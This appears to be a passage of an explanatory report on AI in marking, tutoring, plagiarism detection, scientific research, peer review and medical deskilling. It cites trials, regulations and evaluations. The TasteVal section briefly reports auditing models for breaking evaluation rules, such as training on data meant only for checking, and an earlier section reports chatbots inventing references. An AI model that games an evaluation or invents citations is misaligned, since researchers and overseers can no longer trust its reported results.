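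Schools mark some coursework themselves, under rules from the Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents exam boards. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025) lets teachers use AI to help with marking, but a person must review all of the work in full, decide the mark regardless of the AI's result, and remain responsible for it. This is stricter than asking a teacher to approve a grade suggested by AI, and it removes much of the time saving because most of the time spent marking goes on reading the work.

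The rule does not specify whether the teacher sees the AI's mark before choosing her own. The Greek results are a reason to hide it at first, because so much of the error in each wrong grade remained after the teachers' review. A school could then use the AI's mark as a second opinion and send large disagreements to another teacher. City & Guilds, which awards vocational qualifications, already requires centres that use AI in marking to give guidance on resolving such disagreements, including when to escalate them.

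### Feedback that students can ignore

Comments on practice work need less supervision because a student can question them before they affect a grade. Teachers in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) reported that students questioned the AI's comments and expected a teacher to clarify or correct them. Students in *Humanizing AI Grading* (2026) often found the AI's comments on their programming projects clear and detailed, but many preferred a human grader, partly because the AI overlooked their effort and progress.

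Such feedback can improve students' work. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, in which students who practised mathematical proofs with an AI grader wrote proofs that scored 11% better than those of students without it. But students are less likely to suspect a mistake when a grader marks their answer right. A study by Li and colleagues (2023) found this with software that graded short answers about computer code, and students' learning suffered when it accepted wrong answers.

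A school that relies on complaints will hear mostly about marks that are too low. To find marks that are too high, teachers have to check a sample of the answers that the tool accepted. Showing students a model answer can help too. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), an AI tutor wrongly accepted a computer science student's answer, and she realised the mistake only when it showed her examples of correct ones.

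### Tutoring and what students learn

An AI tutor can improve students' performance during practice while they learn less. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, pupils practised it, and then they took an exam without any help. During practice, one group used only their books and notes, a second had a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had a restricted version. Teachers supplied solutions and common mistakes for the restricted version, and the researchers instructed it to give hints instead of answers.

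In practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils with books alone, and pupils with the restricted tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised with books alone. Pupils who had used the restricted tutor did about as well as the books-only group.

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did not realise they had learned less, so pupils can't be relied on to choose the better tutor. Before the session, teachers supplied the solutions and decided what help pupils should get. That prevented the harm, but the large improvement in practice still didn't carry over to the exam.

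Other tutors have produced gains that lasted beyond the practice. In a Harvard trial by Kestin and colleagues (2025), physics students who used a carefully designed AI tutor at home learned more than twice as much as those in an active-learning class, and in less time. The students were at a highly selective university and took the test straight after the lesson, so the result is weak evidence of what a struggling 14-year-old would remember a month later.

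In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), the AI advised a human tutor instead of the pupil. The tutor saw several suggested replies during an online lesson and decided what to send. The trial covered about 900 tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of lower-rated tutors. Tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. The trial measured mastery with a short test at the end of a lesson, and one of the researchers worked part-time for the tutoring company.

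The tutors who gained most may also have been the least able to spot bad advice. Some tutors complained that suggestions were unsuitable for the child's age, a problem that someone who knows the child can notice even with a weak grasp of the mathematics. In an early pilot, the tool took more than 30 seconds to respond, which was too long for a live lesson.

A later British trial gave the AI a larger role. Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a mathematics platform, reported in 2025 on 165 pupils at five secondary schools. The AI wrote each message, and an expert tutor could revise it before the pupil saw it. Tutors sent 76.4% of the messages unchanged or with only one or two characters altered. Pupils taught this way then solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils taught by human tutors alone. This is encouraging, though the trial was small and the companies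 ran it. No group received the AI's messages unreviewed, so the trial can't show whether the tutors' changes improved the teaching.

### When software flags work as AI-written

Teachers also use software to judge whether a student wrote the work. Many detectors estimate how predictable the words are, because language models tend to choose likely ones. JCQ warns that the detectors' accuracy varies with the AI tool used, the amount of human editing and the student's command of English.

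Some early detectors of AI-written text were very poor. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023, after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The same year, Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them, but almost no essays by American schoolchildren. Newer tools can be much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), at the University of Chicago, found that the best commercial detector they tested made very few errors of either kind.

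A flag from an AI detector isn't proof of cheating, even if the detector's error rate is low. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 students used AI, it flags 80 of them and 18 innocent students. If only 20 used AI, it flags 16 of them and about 20 innocent students, so more than half of the flagged students would be innocent. JCQ suggests that using more than one detector may help, but two detectors that both look for predictable words are likely to flag some of the same innocent students.

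The penalties are severe. In one case JCQ published, an examiner noticed American spellings and unusually sophisticated language in a typed religious studies exam. A detector gave a high probability that AI had written it. The candidate denied this but lost all the marks for that component. The school then said that the results didn't fit the candidate's earlier work, and after detectors flagged other papers, the candidate lost those marks too. An investigation found that the school had left internet access on. The detectors were not the only evidence, but internet access shows only that the candidate could have cheated.

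In another case, an art student researched in their own language and used DeepL to translate the notes into English. The school estimated that AI had influenced 98% of the content, and the student received no marks for the component. The student admitted breaking the rules, but the 98% figure didn't measure how many of the ideas were the student's own.

Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) tells exam boards to treat AI detectors as evidence, never as the sole basis for a decision. A teacher can find better evidence by comparing the work with earlier drafts or asking the student to explain it. Asking also gives the student a way to defend herself when she cannot disprove a detector's probability score.

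Ofqual now doubts that checking work afterwards will always be enough. Its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), sent in November, says it is increasingly hard to establish who wrote unsupervised work, especially long essays. Ofqual plans to propose changes to coursework in A-level history and English. More supervised writing would reduce both cheating and false accusations, but a few hours in an exam room can't test everything a long research project does.

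### What a teacher's judgement adds

Many of the Greek teachers who had reservations about AI grading said it couldn't take account of a pupil's circumstances, such as illness, learning difficulties or abuse at home. One asked how to grade a girl from Egypt who would be "married off at 12" if she had to repeat a year.

A teacher who knows about a girl's troubles should be able to act on that knowledge, but raising her grade may not be the best way. The grade would no longer show what she had learned, and pupils whose teachers didn't know about their troubles would get no such help. The school could record an accurate grade and let the teacher argue separately that the girl should move up. Knowledge of the pupil is a strong reason to give teachers authority over that decision, and over feedback and tutoring. It is a weaker reason for human marking of national exams, where the examiner usually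 doesn't know the pupil.

For exams, the better argument is that students are entitled to reasons they can challenge. Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received a particular mark, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). A language model can produce a convincing explanation for a mark, but Williamson cites research showing that the explanation may not reflect how the model reached it. A student who rebutted the explanation might be arguing against reasons that had no influence on her grade.

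People can also make up their reasons afterwards, and human marking has well-known faults. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) points to extensive evidence of racial and gender bias in teachers' assessments. Software could reduce some of this inconsistency, though Williamson notes that generative AI doesn't always give the same answer the same mark. *Teacher Biases and AI*, a registered trial with real student work, is designed to test whether access to a chatbot changes teachers' grading and biases.

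Some philosophers conclude that critics hold AI to a higher standard of explanation than people. Williamson describes Jocelyn Maclure's reply that institutions compensate for the limits of individual judgement. Exam boards, for example, train examiners, compare their marks and hear appeals because any one examiner can be wrong. This is a good argument against AI marking without such checks. But an exam board could apply similar checks to software, as Texas has partly done, so the argument doesn't prove that a person must give every first mark.

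It does make the appeal essential. A Texan family has to appeal through the school district, and somebody has to pay a fee if the score stands, so a poor family with a good case may never get a person to read the essay. Bauckham warned that England's system of human reviews would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had done the first marking. Exam boards would still need enough experienced examiners for those reviews, even though software had taken over most of the work that gives examiners their experience.

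## Research: evidence, peer review and proof

Research results are usually easier to test than grades, but the difficulty of testing them varies enormously. A colleague might rerun a computation overnight, whereas a second clinical trial could take years, and nobody can go back to see what a team would have discovered by studying something else. An AI tool is most likely to gain authority in practice where checking is hardest, regardless of who signs the paper.

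### Choosing a question

Language models quickly suggest research questions that sound credible and sophisticated, as Al-Hashimi and Jennings (2026) observe in *AI can help with research, but humans must remain accountable*. A researcher then has to find out whether a question is really open, which may take days of reading, and judge whether it deserves years of work, which nobody can check in advance.

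*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same fields chose to do. The agents fell well short of the human communities, and even agent populations up to 17 times larger levelled off well below the human level. Their main weakness was turning a field's general directions into the concrete approaches that people later pursued.

That comparison treats the human choice as correct. A proposal that was better than anything the field tried, or sensible but unfashionable, would count as a miss. The result shows that agents choose differently from researchers, but it is weaker evidence that they choose worse.

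Some physicists think AI agents are worse than people at choosing research problems. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) write in *TheoPhysEval* that agents asked for new problems dwell on details people find uninteresting. When a problem turns out to be too hard, a good researcher finds a simpler one that is just as interesting, but in the physicists' experience agents are poor at this. They admit they can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

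### Searching the literature

An invented reference is the easiest mistake to catch. In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had two models write short papers and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were to works that don't exist. Those models are obsolete, and newer tools can search the web. An author can check a reference in about a minute, or have software do it, and so has little excuse for publishing a false one.

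Checking that a paper supports a claim takes longer than checking that the paper exists. One problem in TheoPhysEval resembled a published calculation in five dimensions but asked about four, and two agents used the published formulas unchanged. On another problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a relevant paper, although the question specified different data. It didn't make that mistake without web access. A reader who confirmed only that the sources were real and relevant would have missed both errors.

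Missing citations are the hardest to find, because the reader has to know the field already. A mathematician complains in *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* that the first idea one of OpenAI's papers presented as new had appeared in a ten-year-old article that the paper didn't cite. A model may not need to look such an article up. Without web search, GPT-6 Astra's score in TheoPhysEval fell only from 49 to 46 out of 50 and Opus's stayed at 46, which suggests to Chandra and colleagues that these models have memorised much of the physics literature. A tool can then reuse a published idea without leaving a search record that leads a reader to its source.

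### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments when someone else has set the problem. On eight machine-learning tasks, the model described each experiment in words, and a separate AI system wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. The model then chose its next experiment. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Each attempt could use one high-end AI chip for 40 hours.

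The measure was how much computing time the best expert and each model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

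These tasks could be scored clearly and quickly, unlike much research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. An AI reviewer found no component that was new to the literature in 540 of the models' submissions, or in the experts' submissions.

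The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between runs of the same experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Suppose chance moves a score by about one point. If a model tries 20 equally good variants once each, the highest score will be nearly two points too high on average, and that variant will look like a real improvement.

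The remedy in this kind of research is to repeat the computing. At the paper's rates, repeating all 40 hours costs $100, less than an hour of an expert's time at $119. In a biology laboratory, repeating an experiment may take weeks and use up scarce samples, so a false success can last much longer.

Repeating a run may not reveal that a tool got its score by breaking the rules, for example by training on data it was supposed to use only for checking. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine each model's run, then confirmed its accusations by hand. This protected against false accusations, but not against violations the auditor missed.

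### Errors in the answer key

Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties much longer. Astra, which could search the web and write code, got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Each agent attempted the set only once, so another run might give a slightly different score.

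The researchers had initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. They then consulted the specialists who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the human solutions. After the specialists corrected the solutions, it was clear that all of those answers were right.

If experts make four mistakes in a 50-question answer key, a perfect tool scores only 92% against it, while a tool that makes only the same four mistakes scores 100%. The problem grows as tools improve. Suppose an expert is wrong on 5% of problems and a tool on 20%, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is wrong, the expert is wrong about one time in six. If the tool's error rate falls to 2%, that share rises to almost three in four.

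When two answers disagree, both should therefore be checked. Some answers that agree need checking too, as in diagnosis. New research has no answer key, but a physicist can test a result on a simple case she can solve by hand, or pay a few dollars for a second agent to derive it another way, though that agent may make the same mistake.

TasteVal, unlike *IdeaTaste*, could show models beating the experts because its scores didn't depend on anyone's opinion. It could score the experts in the same way as the models.

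### What a proof checker confirms

In mathematics, a program can check proofs. Lean is a language in which people or AI systems write out definitions, a theorem and every step of its proof. A small core program then checks that each step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps. It rejects the proof if any step fails, no matter who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds.

A proof formalised in Lean must spell out details that a written proof can leave out. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. One elegant proof relies on a computer being able to carry out some simple operations quickly. Fortnow thought this so obvious that he left it out when he wrote up the proof in 2025, but formalising it in Lean is very complicated. AI is now taking on much of this work. Between the post's first draft and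 its publication, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a major result in the same area.

Lean can't check that the formal theorem is the one people had in mind. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries about this more than about bugs in Lean. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but defines "prime" to include every odd number. The statement is now trivial, since any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean will accept a short proof. Anyone who reads the theorem without checking that definition will think Lean has confirmed the conjecture.

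*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews OpenAI's 6 October 2026 release of solutions to 372 open problems. Of these solutions, 42% came with complete Lean proofs, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though repairs are normal in new mathematics.

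Checking a statement is far less work than checking a proof. One of the papers, on the Riemann zeta function and the spacing of prime numbers, is 199 pages long. Its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses a standard library's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended claim. People still have to read those nine lines, but they can rely on Lean to check the proof.

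### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which much of the theory of hard problems relied. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for each of three switches and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to determine whether all the rules can be satisfied at once. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about 1,000 for ten switches and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for 300.

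Cleverer methods are faster, but the hypothesis set a limit on them. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it held that for some fixed *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps. OpenAI's algorithm replaces *c* with a quantity proportional to

log log *n* / √(log *n*),

which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and so eventually falls below any fixed *c*. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant of proportionality set to 1, it is still 0.97 for a million switches.

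The Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the paper does, so it doesn't verify the paper's exact running time. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the formal statement with the intended one and found that they match for this weaker bound, which is still low enough to refute the hypothesis.

Whether the result matters depends on what somebody wants from it. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments have now lost their support. Fortnow points out that the problems may still be hard, and that the algorithm offers nothing new for others, such as planning a travelling salesman's route. Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, far too many for any computer to store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026),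 Fortnow predicts that no version will beat the method that practical solvers already use. The Lean proof covers none of this, and its validity does not depend on whether the result matters.

People also had to make the proof intelligible. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead efforts to understand and check it, and he recruited Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis in 1999. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, according to a Chinese news report, 许's *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (2026). The team prepared a clearer version before the release and planned a fully human-readable proof, followed by review meetings. Within two days, two other computer scientists posted simpler proofs.

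### Judging papers

In *Our Days Are Numbered* (Computational Complexity, January 2025), Fortnow expected proof checkers to let referees spend less time on correctness and more on whether a result deserves publication. Referees now have far more papers to judge. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 a year earlier, according to *Explaining the New Policies* by the organisers of STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference. If each ICLR paper got three four-hour reviews, the reviews would take 720,000 hours, or about 400 people working full-time for a year.

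Some peer reviewers already use AI to write their reviews. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that AI had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four AI conferences. In November 2025, Pangram Labs, which sells an AI detector, estimated that AI had fully written 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Both estimates are based on the reviews' wording, which can't show whether a reviewer read the paper.

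The rules differ partly because many, but not all, submissions are confidential. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells reviewers not to upload manuscripts to software that can't guarantee confidentiality. ICLR's 2026 rules allowed language models if people disclosed their use, and held reviewers responsible for what they submitted. STOC will publish every submission for its 2027 conference, so reviewers can use language models without breaking confidentiality.

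None of these rules settles how much an AI tool should influence the final decision. At many computing conferences, area chairs read the reviews and recommend which papers to accept. In *Hands-Off or Hands-On?*, Arous, Kennard and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people who had been area chairs for ICLR. Some guided the discussion and argued for promising papers, while others acted more like judges and deferred to the reviewers' consensus. The chairs found it hardest to get reviewers to do their job.

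The researchers showed the chairs mock-ups of four tools, including one that summarised the reviews and one that scored each review's clarity, consistency and tone. The chairs saw that such tools could save effort, but worried about bias, misinterpretation and over-reliance. The interviews took place in August and September 2023, so they don't reflect experience with current systems, but the differences in how chairs work should still matter. A chair who reads the papers can notice when a summary leaves out the main objection, while one who follows the consensus may take the summary for the consensus. The same tool would then have much more influence over the second chair's decisions.

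### Authors who can answer for the work

The medical editors' committee says that a chatbot can't be an author because it can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Al-Hashimi and Jennings make the same argument, even for tools that contribute meaningfully. If a paper contains an invented reference or a false result, someone has to explain it, correct it and bear the consequences. A rule based on who contributed most would be harder to defend, since an AI system may have found a paper's whole proof.

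*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) describes STOC's rules for 2027, which require human authors who are responsible for the submission. Nobody may appear on more than five papers, and authors must disclose substantive use of AI. At least one author must present the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. Fortnow thinks this will check that somebody understands the paper, though he worries that it could disadvantage non-native English speakers. NIH has also limited each researcher to six applications a year since September 2025, and it refuses applications that AI has substantially written.

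Disclosure is the weakest of these requirements. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, imagines an author whose AI supplied both the questions and the answers, but who has read the paper and takes responsibility for it. He asks what a reviewer should do with this information if it doesn't count against the paper. The reviewer could look harder for uncited earlier work, but a good reviewer should do that anyway. If disclosure did count against authors, some would hide their use of AI.

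A Lean proof also lets an author vouch for a theorem without understanding the argument, provided she has checked the formal statement. But the proof alone doesn't enable her to vouch for the theorem's originality or explain why it matters.

### Illusions of understanding

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and M. J. Crockett, a psychologist, warned in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, they describe three illusions. Scientists may believe they understand something more deeply than they do. They may believe they are exploring all possible hypotheses when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. And they may believe a tool has no point of view, when it reflects its makers and its training data.

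The newer evidence on objectivity is mixed. In TheoPhysEval, Astra exposed mistakes in the human solutions, as one would hope from an impartial check, and specialists could confirm those mistakes by redoing the calculation. But if an AI reviewer prefers a certain kind of paper, no calculation can show that the preference is wrong.

The warning about a narrower search has some support. In *IdeaTaste*, even more than 90,000 proposals missed much of what people chose to do. OpenAI's mathematical results came from about 4,000 open problems that people had already stated precisely. Success of this kind could draw researchers towards questions with checkable answers, though it is too early to say whether it has.

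The October proofs were poorly understood, but they created little illusion of understanding. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the day after the release that almost none of them appeared to have been understood by any human yet. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumed that a proof extending his own theorem was correct, partly because it had a Lean version, but said he would need time to digest it.

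The illusion may be more likely when AI explains a proof well. In an experiment described earlier, longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which were right. Fortnow finds that Claude writes up proofs more clearly than OpenAI's model. A reader could easily mistake a smooth explanation for a grasp of the argument.

People could fool themselves this way before AI. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student in 1985 checking every step of a difficult proof. When he began to present it, his adviser stopped him to ask for the intuition behind it, and he "had nothing".

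Universities could use the same test when they hire. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, recommends guidelines from a group of theorists. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards and test how well the candidate understands them, perhaps through a blackboard talk. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that mathematicians might learn from research on how programmers understand code. He studied this partly by recording programmers as they thought aloud while maintaining software. An examiner could apply this research by changing one assumption in a theorem and asking the candidate where the proof fails.

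## Keeping professionals able to judge without the tool

Doctors learn to judge an AI tool's diagnoses by making diagnoses themselves. If the tool does most of that work, they get less of the practice that maintains their judgement, and trainees may never get enough. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when she would stop noticing what a draft leaves out. This problem can grow as the tool improves, because people hand more work to it.

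Deskilling is the loss of a professional's ability to work without the tool. A trainee who relies on a tool from the start may never acquire that ability. Simar Bajaj, a medical student at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a surgeon at Johns Hopkins, consider this the greater danger, according to 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Trainees used to learn by struggling to list the possible diagnoses and finding out which ones they had missed. Now they can ask a chatbot for a nearly perfect list. Bajaj and Sakran argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason might relearn the skill, but one who never learned it may not be able to learn it later.

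A professional can also keep a skill but lose confidence in it. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon of Duke Health as saying, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Something similar may have happened in the heart-sound experiment, where participants gave up good answers for the AI's bad ones. A doctor in that position needs to see how often she was right, and more training would do little for her.

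Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills. The survey can't show whether anyone has become worse at the job.

### The Polish colonoscopy centres

The best-known evidence of actual loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared 19 doctors' unassisted work in the three months before the software arrived with the same doctors' work on AI-free days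 in the three months after.

In colonoscopies done without the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before it was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the software made the doctors less motivated and less focused when working without it.

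The study was observational, so it can't establish that AI caused the fall. It had no comparison centres that carried on without AI. Poland also suspended its national screening programme that winter, on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients on AI-free days were slightly younger, which makes an adenoma less likely, but more of them were men, which makes one more likely. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They couldn't adjust for factors they had no data on, including the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of cases and how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their looking.

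The falls were also largest at the two centres with the highest starting rates. An unusually good three months tends to be followed by more ordinary ones, with or without AI.

The results from the days with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures on those days, more than on AI-free days but less than the original 28.4%. The drop from the original rate could be due to chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been looking less carefully whether or not the software was on.

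*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises published objections to the study. One is that neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly, which would be odd if doctors had lost skill. The point about all adenomas is weak, because their number fell from 0.54 to 0.43 per procedure. That drop of about 20% is almost the same proportion as the main result, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The figures for advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, are more reassuring, with 0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after.

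### Later studies that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. They worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
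|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its starting rate, but a real change is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a final rate of about 23%, a fall of five points, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss.

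The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be good news for doctors' long-term skill, but if a hospital's software fails, its doctors have to work well without it that same day, and the Polish comparison is closer to that situation.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI held steady and doctors who started with high rates improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal". But over three years, doctors may improve for reasons unrelated to AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. There is therefore little evidence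 that experienced doctors lose skill, and there isn't much more that they keep it.

### Questions before answers

For students, the proposed remedy is a tool that asks for their reasoning before giving them anything. In a 2026 preprint described by Bihorac, Fan and colleagues tested this by randomising 496 fourth-year medical students in China, of whom they analysed 389. Some students used an AI system that gave answers on request, some used one that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, and others worked through the hard cases alone.

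A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, every student tried one difficult case. Of those who had started with only the reasoning prompts, 24.6% reached the right diagnosis, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start and 9% of those who'd had no AI.

The trial supports asking questions first. Students who could get answers from AI did at least as well as those who worked alone, so the trial doesn't support the fear that getting answers leaves students worse off than having no AI. It also doesn't compare the software with a teacher who asks the same questions, as Bihorac does on her ward rounds. The result depends on a single case, which three quarters of students got wrong even in the best group. The analysis also left out 107 students, more than a fifth of the total. If weaker students were more likely to drop out of one group than another, the groups were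 no longer comparable.

Other experiments give mixed results. In *Beyond Access* (2026), statistics students with a guided AI system scored 23 points higher on one unaided quiz than students with no AI, and 16 points higher than students with unrestricted AI. The 16-point difference could be due to chance, as could the guided group's lead on the final exam. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which neither guided nor unrestricted AI changed scores on an unaided exam, though students with AI attempted fewer practice questions. In the Turkish school trial described earlier, a tutor that gave hints avoided the harm done by an ordinary chatbot but didn't raise exam scores. Prompts seem to be a sensible precaution with a modest and uncertain benefit.

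Training with AI need not weaken people's ability to work without it. *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* found that, when working without AI, students who had trained with it read X-rays for tooth decay about as accurately as students who had trained conventionally. The training was short, and the students had already completed a radiology course.

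### Regular work without the tool

Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills. Bajaj and Sakran recommend that trainees regularly handle cases without AI, and the World Economic Forum piece recommends the same for anyone who oversees AI. Both sources cite pilots, who switch off the autopilot to maintain their manual flying skills.

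The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that periodic unassisted work preserves skill. After the AI software arrived, the doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 procedures (47%) without it. If deskilling caused the fall in detection, doing nearly half their procedures unassisted didn't prevent it, and one unassisted day a month would hardly do better. One reason may be that the doctors got little feedback when they worked without the AI, because a doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out.

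Working without AI can also harm patients. Suppose a hospital does 10,000 colonoscopies a year, and its software helps doctors find adenomas in three more patients out of every hundred. If the hospital reserves 1,000 procedures for practice without the software, doctors will miss adenomas in about 30 patients that they would have found with it. Suppose the software is also down for another 100 procedures, and that doctors without practice would detect adenomas in six fewer of those patients, the full drop seen in Poland. Practice would prevent those six misses, far fewer than the 30 it causes. It could still be worthwhile if it made doctors better at spotting what the software misses. Raising detection by about 0.3 percentage points in the remaining 8,900 procedures would make up the difference.

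Doctors can avoid this trade-off by practising on recordings of past procedures with known findings. Each doctor marks the growths she sees, then learns which ones she missed. This takes time, and it trains her to spot growths but not to handle the camera. Similarly, a reviser could translate a page from scratch before comparing it with the machine's draft, and a teacher could mark a batch of old scripts whose agreed grades she hasn't seen. Professionals can also practise during ordinary work by forming a view before seeing the tool's answer, whether or not this improves accuracy in that case.

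### Testing unaided skill

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose periodic "AI-off" assessments. They measure the change in a person's unaided performance, *Q*, between two dates:

drift = (*Q*₂ − *Q*₁)/(*t*₂ − *t*₁).

A doctor who scores 90% on a test in January and 80% in July has a drift of about −1.7 percentage points a month. Di Santi and Florida want this figure to stay at or above zero. They have tried the measure only in a computer simulation, so it isn't known whether such tests would protect anyone's skill.

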